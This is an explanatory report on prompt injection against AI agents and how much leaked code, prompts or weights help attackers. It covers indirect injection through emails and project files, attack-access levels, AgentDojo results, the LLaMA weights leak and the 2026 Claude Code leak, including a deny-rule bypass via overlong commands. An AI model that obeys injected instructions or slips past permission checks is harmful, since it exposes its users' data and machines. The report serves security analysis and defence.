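# Leaked model source code as an aid to prompt injection

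## What a language-model system consists of and how prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The text may be in a web page, an email or a code file that the model reads while working. It does the most damage when the model can act, such as by sending mail, moving money or running commands. Companies that build such systems publish some parts and keep others private, but private parts occasionally leak, as the source code of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, did in March 2026. The worry is that attackers will study leaked code and write better injections. How justified that worry is depends on which part leaked, because "the model" that a customer talks to is a system of separate parts.

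### The parts of a deployed system

The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Training code produces them, usually in three stages, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of internet data, then trains on a smaller set of example answers, and then goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. To answer a customer, the system runs inference code instead of training code. The inference code loads the weights, feeds them an input and produces the output piece by piece. The weights are stored in separate files from both programs.

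A tokenizer cuts text into fragments called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. Most tokens stand for words or parts of words, but a few are special tokens, reserved entries that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as carrying structure rather than linguistic content. They mark, for example, where a message starts and ends.

A chat template puts those markers in place when it turns a list of labelled system, user and tool messages into one sequence. Templates exist because a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a software library for running models, explains. Formats differ even between models built from the same base model, and a model that receives the wrong markers performs far worse.

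A language-model system also includes a system prompt and a harness. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, written in plain language and placed before the user's request. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and checks permissions.

Many deployments also use classifiers to inspect inputs or outputs. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested one that scanned every tool result for injected instructions and stopped the agent when it found any. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) used two filters, one to strip needless private data from what the agent sends to tools and one to remove suspicious instructions from what the tools return. A classifier can also work on the model's internal activity instead of its text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing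 in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses such classifiers to flag injected instructions in its model Claude Opus 5.

### One email, from request to tool call

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the newest email in her inbox. The email, from a caterer, confirms lunch for Friday and ends by asking the reader to put the lunch in the calendar. The caterer means no harm, but a malicious request would work the same way.

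The harness first assembles the system prompt, a description of each available tool (one reads mail, one adds calendar entries) and the user's request. The chat template joins them, the tokenizer turns the combined text into numbers, and the inference code runs the weights on those numbers. To read mail, the model has to generate a tool call because it cannot open a mailbox itself. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as structured output that selects a tool and supplies values for its arguments. In OpenAI's published format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, a special token at the end of the output signals the call, and generation stops there.

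The harness then reads the call, fetches the email, adds its text to the conversation as a message with the role "tool", and runs the model again on everything so far. In OpenAI's worked example, which uses a question about the weather, the instructions, tool definitions, question, model's reasoning, call and returned temperature are all in one string.

So the input to the second run contains sentences by three people: the developer, the user and the caterer. The model may now write a summary that mentions the caterer's request. It may also generate a second tool call that adds the lunch to the calendar. The harness receives that call in the same form as if the user had asked for it. Dong and colleagues call a tool call syntactically valid if it fits the tool's interface, and authorised if the task at hand permits the operation. The harness may validate, change, block or execute the call,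 and a harness that checks only syntactic validity will create the calendar entry.

A calendar entry is harmless, and some users would welcome it. But every step would run the same way if the caterer's sentence were replaced with a request to forward last month's invoices to an outside address.

### Trusted and untrusted text in one sequence

NIST traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which a database executes typed text as a command. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that, within the network, only the markers distinguish the system prompt from a tool result. The architecture does not separate the two, and the same attention mechanism (the computation by which each token draws on others in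 the sequence) processes both.

The markers are still useful, because a real special token can enter the sequence only through the chat template. If an email contains the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them up into ordinary text. A model could therefore identify who wrote any passage from the last genuine marker before it, and Edelman and colleagues point out that a network with only two layers could do this. Training does not guarantee that a model learns this rule. In ordinary conversations, a message's style and layout also nearly always indicate its author, so a model can come to rely on those cues and perform well until someone imitates them.

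Developers also train models on an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's order for gpt-oss, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant, tool, so the caterer's email ranks last because it arrives as a tool result. But the hierarchy is a tendency in the model's weights, and no code enforces it. A blanket rule against acting on anything in a tool result would prevent useful work. If the user had said "do whatever the caterer needs", adding the lunch would have been the right response to the same email.

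### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the system prompt. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its sales rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material that the model reads while working, and may never interact with the system directly. According to NIST, direct injection requires query access, while indirect injection requires control of a resource that the model will later read.

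Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. At the time, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompts. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had it open beside the page. Other routes it listed include emails, code that a programmer imports, and snippets that a user copies from a hostile site and pastes into a chat.

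Jailbreaking is an attempt, usually by the user, to get past a model's safety training and obtain prohibited content. The term overlaps with prompt injection. NIST classifies jailbreaking under direct attacks and notes that a jailbreak can override a system prompt. The difference matters for reading the evidence because a jailbreaker wants something the model should refuse to everyone, whereas an injector often wants something the model routinely does for its rightful user, such as forwarding a message or paying a bill. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop injections that ask for such ordinary actions.

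Jailbreaking and prompt injection also differ in what counts as success. Many jailbreak tests count an attack as successful when the model produces the forbidden text. An injection against an agent has to make it call particular tools with the correct arguments, sometimes several in a row. Researchers developed most of the well-known automated attack methods for jailbreaking, and Hofer and colleagues had to adapt two of them before testing them on agents. A high success rate in the jailbreaking literature is therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work as an injection.

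### Attack surface and attack success rate

The attack surface of a system is the set of points at which an attacker's input can reach and affect it. For the email assistant, it includes message bodies, attachments, calendar invitations from strangers and any web page the assistant opens. Each new tool that brings in outside text enlarges the surface. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workplace, 92% of the attacks succeeded. They suggest the rate was high because attackers there control a large share of what the tools return. A test result from one attack surface may also not hold on another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this problem using 13 models from six providers and two attack surfaces.

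The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, under a stated test:

attack success rate = (cases in which the attacker's goal is met) ÷ (cases tried)

The measured success rate of an attack depends on the test. Debenedetti and colleagues compared four phrasings of the same attack. When they let the attacker use whichever phrasing worked best in each case, the rate rose by another 10%. The rate can also be low because a weak model obeys the injection but fails to complete the attacker's task.

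Edelman and colleagues dealt with a related problem by adding a baseline. They gave each model the attacker's tasks twice, once as a request from the user and once inside a tool result made to look like a user's message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the user and 29.7% for the attacker. Taken alone, 29.7% suggests a model that resists most injections. Next to the baseline, it suggests a model that in this test hardly distinguished the attacker from the user at all. (The test was generous to the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool result without a filter in the way.)

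### AgentDojo

Many of the measurements of injection against agents come from AgentDojo, a test environment built by Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs. It simulates four domains: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each has its own dummy data and tools, with 74 tools across the four. Placeholders in the data mark where injections can be inserted, in places an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page.

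A test case pairs a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might want to know how many appointments she has on a certain day, while the attacker wants the agent to send out a security code from her inbox. The attack under test supplies text for the placeholders, and the agent works on the user's request. Two short programs then inspect the outcome, including the state of the simulated accounts. One checks whether the agent did the user's task, and the other checks whether it did the attacker's. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

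AgentDojo reports the attack success rate, utility under attack, and benign utility, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. The two utility measures show whether the agent is still useful, since an agent that does nothing also has an attack success rate of zero.

The 2024 version of the test had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 cases when paired within each domain. *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 cases for version 1.2.1. All of the growth is in Workspace, which went from 240 cases to 560 and now makes up 59% of the total. The US AI Safety Institute's modified copy, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, also added injection tasks about mass data theft to Workspace. Rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable. For GPT-4o under much the same attack, Debenedetti and colleagues measured 47.7% on the older set and Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured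 57.7% on the newer one, and the change in the mix of cases may account for some of that gap.

A low attack success rate against AgentDojo's stock attacks is also weak evidence that a system is secure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reduced the 57.7% rate to zero with a single filter on tool results, which lowered benign utility by about nine points. They took the result partly as a sign that the stock attacks are too weak. AgentDojo's designers intended others to add attacks tailored to a given defence. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo also confines each attack to one session, so it misses injections that are stored in an agent's memory and take effect later.

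### The claim about leaks, in four steps

The idea that leaked code or design helps attackers write injections bundles together four statements:

1. Inside knowledge reveals exploitable biases, meaning systematic tendencies of a model or its harness that an attacker can predict and use.
2. Inside knowledge helps an attacker build a surrogate model, a stand-in under the attacker's own control.
3. Attacks that work on the surrogate also work on the target.
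4. A leak therefore gives attackers more than they could get by querying the system, which is to say from black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs and nothing more.

An attacker doesn't need all four statements to be true. Someone who learns from leaked code how a harness labels its tool results could exploit that without a surrogate. But the fourth statement, a comparison, can be false even if the other three are true, because patient querying might reveal the same weaknesses.

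Early results give some reason for doubt. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, which counts against the third statement for that pairing of models. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model, which reveal far less than source code would. Correct names raised the attack success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, but a wrong name for either cut it to about 23%, so knowing the names may help mainly by preventing wrong guesses. Much of the research can't settle the fourth statement because it assumes well-informed attackers. Hofer and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who already knows the prompt templates, the tool descriptions and the conventions for calling tools, as if the system's design were public, and they include no uninformed attacker for comparison.

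## What code, prompts and weights each let an attacker do

"Leaked source code" can mean half a dozen different things when the system is a language model, and most of them contain nothing that the model learned. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for developers and security staff, separates two kinds that outsiders tend to merge. Framework code is a general library, such as PyTorch or JAX, that carries out the calculations on specialised chips. Model code uses that library to define one network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has and of what types. Neither contains the weights. A company also has training code, inference code, a harness and perhaps the code of a classifier or two, and a headline about its leaked "AI source code" could refer to any of these. (The Claude Code leak of March 2026 concerned a harness.)

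Someone who obtains only a language model's code can build a network of exactly the right shape, but it will produce gibberish because its weights are still random numbers. This differs from ordinary software such as a word processor, whose source code is usually enough to build a working copy and see why the program behaves as it does.

### White-box, black-box and grey-box access

Security researchers describe attackers by what they can see. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a test of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, define three levels of access:

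- **White-box.** The attacker has the architecture and all the weights, can observe the network's internal states, and can compute gradients of any internal or output value with respect to the inputs or the weights.
- **Black-box with logits.** The attacker can send any input and gets back the model's scores for every possible output, but has no weights and no gradients. (Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.)
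- **Black-box, generation only.** The attacker can send any input and sees only the finished text.

A gradient estimates, in one calculation, how much a chosen output would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. Without one, an attacker has to try changes and see what happens.

NIST defines these terms differently. In its general definition, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows both but not the training data. So someone who steals a model's weights but not its training data has white-box access according to Nasr and colleagues and grey-box access according to NIST. For prompt injection, the definition of Nasr and colleagues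 is more useful because computing a gradient requires the architecture and the weights but not the training data. The grey-box attacker who matters most for leaks has the harness code, the prompts or some records of tool calls, but not the weights.

NIST also distinguishes what an attacker knows from what an attacker can do. Leaked code may show which files or messages the agent opens, but an attacker using indirect injection still has to get text into one of them. A leaked copy also does not let an attacker change the code that the company runs. NIST lists that capability separately, as source code control, in its chapter on predictive AI.

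### What the attacker knows of the task

Hofer and colleagues also distinguish attackers by how much they know about the agent's task, independent of their access to the model. In the single-task setting, the attacker knows the user's exact request and the state of the environment, including file names and recipients' addresses. In the task-universal setting, the attacker knows neither and prepares one injection against a set of representative tasks, hoping it will work on others.

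Leaked code does not reveal a user's task or data. The source code of an email assistant, for example, does not contain anyone's email. But an attacker may not need this information much. In tests by Hofer and colleagues on 80 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo, task-universal injections did as well as single-task ones or better. They attribute this partly to the model's input, which usually already contains what the attacker would otherwise have to know, such as the conventions for calling tools, so the injected text only has to steer the model into using it.

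Their notation is also a convenient way to see what each kind of leak supplies. They write the agent's whole input as

x = C(x_fixed, x_adv)

where x_adv is the attacker's text, x_fixed is everything else (system prompt, tool definitions, user's request), and C is the procedure that puts the attacker's text into its place among the rest. The attacker looks for the x_adv that maximises

P_θ(y* | C(x_fixed, x_adv))

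which is the probability that a model with weights θ, given that input, produces the output y* that the attacker wants. Leaked harness code supplies most of C and the tool definitions in x_fixed. A leaked system prompt supplies another piece of x_fixed. Only the weights supply θ. The user's request is also in x_fixed, and it is in none of the developer's files.

Nasr and colleagues, like Hofer and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a convention that security research takes from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Their labels therefore describe only access to θ, and they assume that the attacker knows C. For instance, the "black-box" attacker of Hofer and colleagues has grey-box access to the agent as a whole. A reader who uses their black-box results to judge what outsiders can do without a leak will overestimate the outsiders, at least in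 theory.

### What each part supplies

| Leaked part | What it reveals | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness code | How the program builds the model's input, which tools exist, and which checks run before a tool call | Reading the rules that the software enforces; running a copy of the harness, with the real model behind it if the provider sells access | Running the model offline; computing gradients |
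| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | Reading the rules that the developer wants the model to follow; placing the same prompt before another model | Knowing how reliably the model follows those rules; computing gradients |
| Chat template and tokenizer | The markers between messages, and how text splits into tokens | Reconstructing the form of the sequence that the model receives | Running the model; computing gradients; putting genuine special tokens into an email if the system encodes outside text as plain text |
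| Training code | How the developer prepared data and rewarded answers | Reading what the developer tried to teach; training a similar model, given the data and the computing power | Recovering the weights; computing the target's gradients |
| Classifier code | What a filter inspects, when it runs, and what follows an alarm | Reading the filter's rules; running a copy if it consists of rules alone | Predicting the verdicts of a learned classifier without that classifier's own weights |
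| Weights | What the model learned, in a form that people cannot read | Running a copy offline with suitable inference code; computing gradients; retraining the copy | Reading the harness's checks or the system prompt; changing the developer's own copy |

An attacker can read leaked code and prompts, and can search the harness code for a word such as "permission". The model itself runs on its weights, which are not readable, so an attacker has to experiment with them to learn anything.

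Of all the code, training code is the furthest from a working model. A competitor might learn a lot from it, but would also need the data and hardware to copy the model. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Even with the data and hardware, a second training run would produce different weights. Training code is mostly useful to a prompt injection attacker as a hint. If it shows that the developer trained the model against certain kinds of injection, the attacker can try others.

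The system prompt is the part an attacker is most likely to get without a leak. NIST lists prompt extraction, which uses queries to draw out the hidden instructions, as a separate attack and notes that the instructions may be relevant to security.

An attacker who has the weights also needs the chat template and tokenizer. Gipiškis and colleagues, in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, report that changes in separators, capital letters or spacing can shift performance significantly across model sizes. Tokenization also depends on context. Hofer and colleagues had to account for the possibility that a sequence of tokens, once turned into text and placed in a full prompt, would split into different tokens from the ones they had optimised. Without the correct template and tokenizer, an attacker may compute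 gradients on a sequence that the target never receives.

### How OWASP classifies leaks

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains an open guide to AI threats called the AI Exchange. Its entry titled "source code/configuration leak", in *3. Development-time threats*, covers only code and configuration "that leads to the model", meaning what developers use to preprocess data and train the model. It therefore does not cover a case such as Claude Code. The only impact the entry lists is a breach of the model's intellectual property, and it does not mention prompt injection.

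OWASP mentions prompt injection in its entry on stolen models. A competitor may profit from the theft, or an attacker may practise on the copy without the rate limits, access controls and detection mechanisms that protect the live service. OWASP says attackers can use this practice to prepare prompt injection, "experimenting to find attack inputs that work". In a 2025 edition of the guide, OWASP already described attacks on stolen models that evade such protections, but did not mention prompt injection in that entry. The wording on source code has hardly changed between the two editions.

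A leaked harness fits neither entry. OWASP's *4. Runtime conventional security threats* leaves weaknesses that are not specific to AI to the general literature on application security, and most harness code is ordinary application code. The same page counts system prompts as augmentation data, its term for information that a system inserts into the model's input, and treats their exposure as a loss of confidentiality. The guide therefore divides a file containing a harness and its prompts between two categories. Neither covers what an attacker could learn from seeing both together, namely which text reaches the model, how it is labelled, and which checks run on the result.

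That omission doesn't show that harness leaks are harmless to the agent's users, because OWASP sorts threats by the asset an attacker reaches, and its categories are older than most coding agents. Within those limits, the difference between the entries is reasonable. An attacker with stolen weights can rehearse in private against the actual model, which training code alone doesn't allow.

### Mixed cases

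Real attackers seldom fit one label, because a deployed agent has several parts and each can be open or closed.

Architecture code without weights falls in NIST's grey-box range, but it is among the least useful kinds of grey-box knowledge for prompt injection. The attacker can compute gradients through a network of the right shape, but if its weights are random, those gradients give no information about the target. The architecture could help the attacker build a surrogate model, although they would still have to find or train weights that behave like the target's.

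Weights without training code are far more useful to an attacker. The attacker can run the model, inspect its internal states and compute gradients, which meets every condition of Nasr and colleagues' white-box level. The attacker may still lack the model code. Google explains that some file formats store this code with the weights, while others require developers to copy it separately. If the code is stored separately, the weights are of little use until the attacker obtains or reconstructs the architecture.

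Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant by running an open-weight model inside a closed harness. The attacker has θ but lacks C and most of x_fixed: the bank's system prompt, its tools and the way it wraps a customer's message. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, but only for a guessed input. The bank may also have fine-tuned the model, which NIST describes as a common way to adapt one. In that case, the attacker has only a close relative of the model in use, and an attack developed on it may or may not transfer to the bank's version.

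When a closed model runs inside an open harness, an attacker can run the published harness on a private machine, connect it to the real model through a paid account, and watch every tool call. The attacker can then test injections on a close copy of the whole agent without stealing the weights, but every attempt passes through the provider's servers. Gipiškis and colleagues call this arrangement structured access and point out that a provider can monitor use and revoke access. A leak that exposes a closed harness gives attackers roughly the same abilities. The leak may add less if the harness is a program that customers install, since an attacker could already run it. Reading the code would then mainly help explain why a particular attempt failed.

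The labels disagree most over an interface that returns token probabilities. A model computes a logit z for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

Some interfaces return logits or log probabilities along with the text. Nasr and colleagues count this as black-box access. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places attacks that rely on logits among the white-box and grey-box methods. NIST treats log probabilities as a richer form of query access, which is more a matter of the attacker's capability than of the attacker's knowledge. Comparing "grey-box" success rates across papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

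Token probabilities help an attacker compare injections that fail. Suppose the agent writes the same harmless summary in response to two different wordings. If the probabilities show that the second wording raised the chance of the unwanted first token from 0.1% to 2%, the attacker knows which one to develop. This is still weaker than a gradient, because the attacker learns only about wordings already tried. Access to the probabilities doesn't depend on a leak, since the provider decides whether to return them and can stop.

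### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

The best-known leak of weights was that of Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Within weeks, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link from which anyone could download what *Runaway LLaMA* describes as the entire package. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model and reported that 4chan members claimed to be running the model on their own machines.

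Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process and defended its release strategy. It also filed takedown requests, including one for a GitHub repository that was offline by the time of Vice's report. According to Fortune (2023), Meta said it would continue its open research practices, and the leak intensified an existing debate over whether AI developers should publish their models.

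Everyone who downloaded a working copy of LLaMA had what Nasr and colleagues call white-box access. This did not expose a particular agent to injection, because Meta had shared the models for research and the leak included no email assistant or coding tool with users to attack. The leak shows that weights can escape, but it gives little evidence of how attackers use them for injection. It matters to injection indirectly, because it gave more people a capable model on which they could develop attacks without a provider watching.

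Gipiškis and colleagues describe the same route to a leak. A developer gives a select group access, a member passes the weights on, and the source of the leak becomes harder to trace as the group grows. They write that leaked weights make it easier to find adversarial examples (inputs built to make a model fail), draw out dangerous capabilities, and extract confidential information from the training data. They cite earlier research for these points but don't measure how much easier any of this becomes. NIST adds that control of the weights lets an attacker fine-tune away a model's refusals. This is serious for misuse but matters little for injection, because the victim's agent still runs the developer's unmodified copy.

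Gipiškis and colleagues also stress that a developer cannot decommission a model once its weights are public. The developer cannot recall leaked prompts or harness code either, but these go out of date faster. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and change a permission check in the next release, which leaves attackers studying an old version. The developer has to train another model and move customers to it before stolen weights become obsolete, and until then the attacker's copy matches the model in service.

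## The Claude Code leak of March 2026

The Claude Code leak gave outsiders the harness of a widely used agent but none of its weights, whereas the LLaMA leak released weights without an agent. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and search code. An attacker who hijacks it with a prompt injection may therefore reach the passwords and access keys on that machine.

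### From a packaging mistake to thousands of copies

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers publish and download packages. Companies usually minify the code in such a package, using a build tool to strip out the comments and shorten the names. The program still runs, but the code is hard to read. A source map is a debugging file that links minified code back to the original, and companies normally keep it private.

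On 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with its source map. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of the original TypeScript became readable. Accounts differ on where the code was. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes it as embedded in the 59.8-megabyte map. InfoQ's article and Noles's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describe a map that pointed to a downloadable archive.

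Anthropic told CNBC, in a statement quoted by InfoQ, that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said no customer data or credentials were involved and that it was taking steps to prevent another leak. Bun, the tool that built the package, generates source maps by default, and Anthropic's packaging settings did not exclude them. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, another software vendor, cites a report that a known bug in Bun was the likely cause. The bug could explain why the map existed, but excluding source maps would still have kept it out of the package.

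Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. InfoQ reports that some 2025 versions of Claude Code also contained full source maps until Anthropic pulled them. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) adds that days before this leak, the company had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model.

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88, but the code had already spread. Its *Changelog* now skips from 2.1.87 on 29 March to 2.1.89 on 1 April. Trend Micro counts thousands of copies on the code-hosting site GitHub within hours, and reports that Anthropic sent takedown notices under US copyright law. The notices may have affected more repositories than Anthropic intended. According to a TechCrunch headline listed by The Slop, an AI-written news site and a weak source, Anthropic took down thousands of repositories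 and called the move an accident.

IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) reports that people could still find the code on 1 April, despite the takedowns. It also raises a legal doubt about how much of the code Anthropic can claim as its own if Claude wrote parts of it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that a student, Sigrid Jin, and a collaborator, Yeachan Heo, used ten AI agents to reconstruct the program in a few hours and published the result.

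### What the code contained

The leak covered nearly everything that happens on the user's side of the connection to the model. InfoQ lists about 40 tools, each with its own permission checks, and a component of about 46,000 lines that calls the model and manages its replies. Other parts handle long-term memory and run several agents in parallel. Trend Micro also lists how the system prompts are built, the boundaries of the sandbox (a restricted area in which commands run) and the decision logic of internal safety classifiers.

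The leaked text includes instructions to the model on how to deal with prompt injection. *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (Salmon, 2026) quotes Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium, who read the code and found that the passage on injection opens with "If you suspect". Other passages are instructions to be careful or use judgment. She concluded that Claude Code has real technical controls, such as the sandbox, but that a meaningful portion of its defences depends on the model's judgment.

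That shows an attacker where a persuasive injection might be enough and where it would still have to get past ordinary code. It does not show how often the model detects an injection.

The code also contained features that Anthropic had not released. KAIROS would let Claude Code keep working in the background and act on what it detects. ULTRAPLAN appears to send complex planning to Anthropic's servers. BUDDY is an animated pet that sits beside the input box. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the leaked notes listed a BUDDY teaser for 1 to 7 April. Anthropic released the pet on 1 April, so at least some of the notes were current.

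KAIROS is the most relevant of these to injection because a background agent would give its user fewer chances to notice a strange action and stop it. But the feature was still in development when it leaked, and attackers can't inject instructions into an agent until someone runs it.

Another mechanism sends fake tool definitions to spoil the data of competitors who train their own models on recorded Claude answers. Trend Micro argues that competitors can now recognise and remove the fakes. This could help someone train a surrogate model, although Trend Micro reports no case of it.

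The leak did not include the model weights, training data, customer data or credentials. SecurityWeek infers that outsiders can see how Claude Code is meant to work but cannot recreate it. They cannot recreate the model, but they can still run a copy of the harness on Anthropic's model through a paid account.

### How much was new

Some developers thought the alarm was overblown. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because every installed copy contained the program in minified form and the prompts as plain text. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) similarly notes that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, and that Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice. Axios considered the news to be the roadmap, with its plans for longer tasks, better memory and teams of agents.

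InfoQ acknowledges that the minified code was always accessible, but calls the original, with its names, comments and file structure, "a qualitatively different level of exposure". It also quotes a commenter who feared that attackers who knew where the injection defences apply could look for a way around them, and that those who knew the system prompt wouldn't have to guess which wording would fit it.

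The sceptics have a strong case about the prompts. Minification can rename functions without changing what they do, but it leaves prompts word for word because shortening them would change the model's input. An attacker who wanted an injection to imitate the wording of Claude Code's prompts could therefore have extracted them before 31 March.

Minified permission checks give the same results as the originals, but they lack the comments explaining why engineers wrote them that way and the names that would help a reader find them. The claim that the minified copy held the entire source may also be overstated, since build tools can drop code that the public version never runs. Anyone who had saved a source map from 2025 already had readable code, though of an earlier version.

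The sceptics' argument also applies to Claude Code as it was at the time. On 17 April, Anthropic replaced the bundled JavaScript with a native binary, a program compiled for one type of computer. The release note gives no reason for the change. Text such as prompts can often still be extracted from a binary, but the logic is usually harder to follow than in minified JavaScript.

### The permission flaw

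On 2 April, two days after the leak, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Claude Code's permission checks. Adversa is a security company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Users can write deny rules, which are supposed to block particular commands outright. When the model proposes a command made of several shorter ones, the harness checks each part against these rules. Anthropic's engineers had found that very long commands froze the interface, so they set a limit on the number of parts. Above that limit, the harness skipped the individual checks and asked the user for permission, even if a deny rule covered one of the parts.

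The engineers reasoned, in a source code comment, that people do not write commands that long. Adversa AI points out that a model might write one if a hostile file contained instructions to do so. Claude Code reads an instruction file in each project it opens, and anyone who publishes a project can write that file. In Adversa's scenario, a programmer downloads the project, asks Claude Code to build it, and approves a command that a deny rule should have blocked.

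The flaw is an exploitable bias in the harness and would exist with any model. It doesn't make the injection more persuasive. The missing check matters only after the hostile file has gotten the model to propose the command. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa as saying that Claude caught some obviously malicious commands during testing and refused to run them. Adversa believed that a better disguised injection could get past this too.

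The published demonstration is narrower than the danger Adversa AI describes. Adversa asked Claude Code directly for a forbidden command instead of planting the request in a project file. Claude Code then displayed a message that the command had too many parts to check individually, and would run it only if the user agreed. This is a failure, because a user who writes a deny rule expects a refusal, but it is not quite the silent bypass described in Adversa's title, at least when a user is present to answer the prompt.

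Automated systems are more exposed. Software companies often run agents in build pipelines, which compile and test code with no person present. Salmon quotes two security executives who warn that a request for approval may go through without review there. Both run companies that sell controls for AI systems, but their concern follows from how the flaw works.

Adversa AI blames the flaw on the cost of running the model, arguing that security checks compete with the user's work for tokens. Its own repair advice undercuts this argument, because it describes the deny-rule check as string matching that takes little compute, which ordinary code can do without calling the model. The documented problem was a frozen interface, and the fix removed this check along with others that took more compute.

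### When Anthropic fixed it

SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit*, citing The Register, reports that when the flaw was disclosed, Anthropic had a newer command parser that applied deny rules correctly but had not enabled it in public versions. On 4 April, Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, and quoted a phrase from the release notes about the degradation of deny rules.

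The release notes don't support that reading. Anthropic applies the phrase to the PowerShell tool, which runs Windows commands, but Adversa found the flaw in the code for Bash, a different command language. Version 2.1.90 is also dated 1 April, the day before Adversa's post. Anthropic tightened the Bash checks in general on 8 April. On 9 April it fixed a bug that made Claude Code ask for permission when a Bash deny rule should have blocked the command. This is the same failure, but the note ties it to a particular combination of commands, not to length.

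No entry up to 18 April mentions the size limit. Anthropic may have fixed it in any of these releases without saying so, since release notes often omit details of security fixes. The public record therefore gives no firm date for the fix, and 1 April, the date implied by Adversa's note, is probably wrong.

### Whether the leak was necessary to find it

The leaked source code was probably not necessary for finding the lapse, though it very likely helped. Claude Code displayed a message about the lapse on the screen, so anyone who tried a long enough command could have discovered it without the source. Outsiders had also found related flaws before March. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), a security advisory published on 3 February, describes a way to write files outside the permitted folder without a request for permission. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), published three days later, describes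 a case in which Claude Code read a file despite a deny rule because it reached the file through a link. Corgea credits the second discovery to a researcher on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws.

Those researchers cannot have used the March leak, although they may have had the minified code or one of the 2025 source maps. Their findings show that people who looked were already finding flaws in the permission system.

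The leak gave Adversa AI details that testing could not. Adversa cites the exact lines of code, an internal ticket about the frozen interface, the comment recording the engineers' assumption, and the second parser that handled the problem correctly. A tester without the source might have found the gap by luck or patience, but would not have known where to look or why it existed. Two days is also fast, but it is impossible to tell from one case how much time the leak saved, because nobody knows when Adversa or anyone else would have found the flaw without it.

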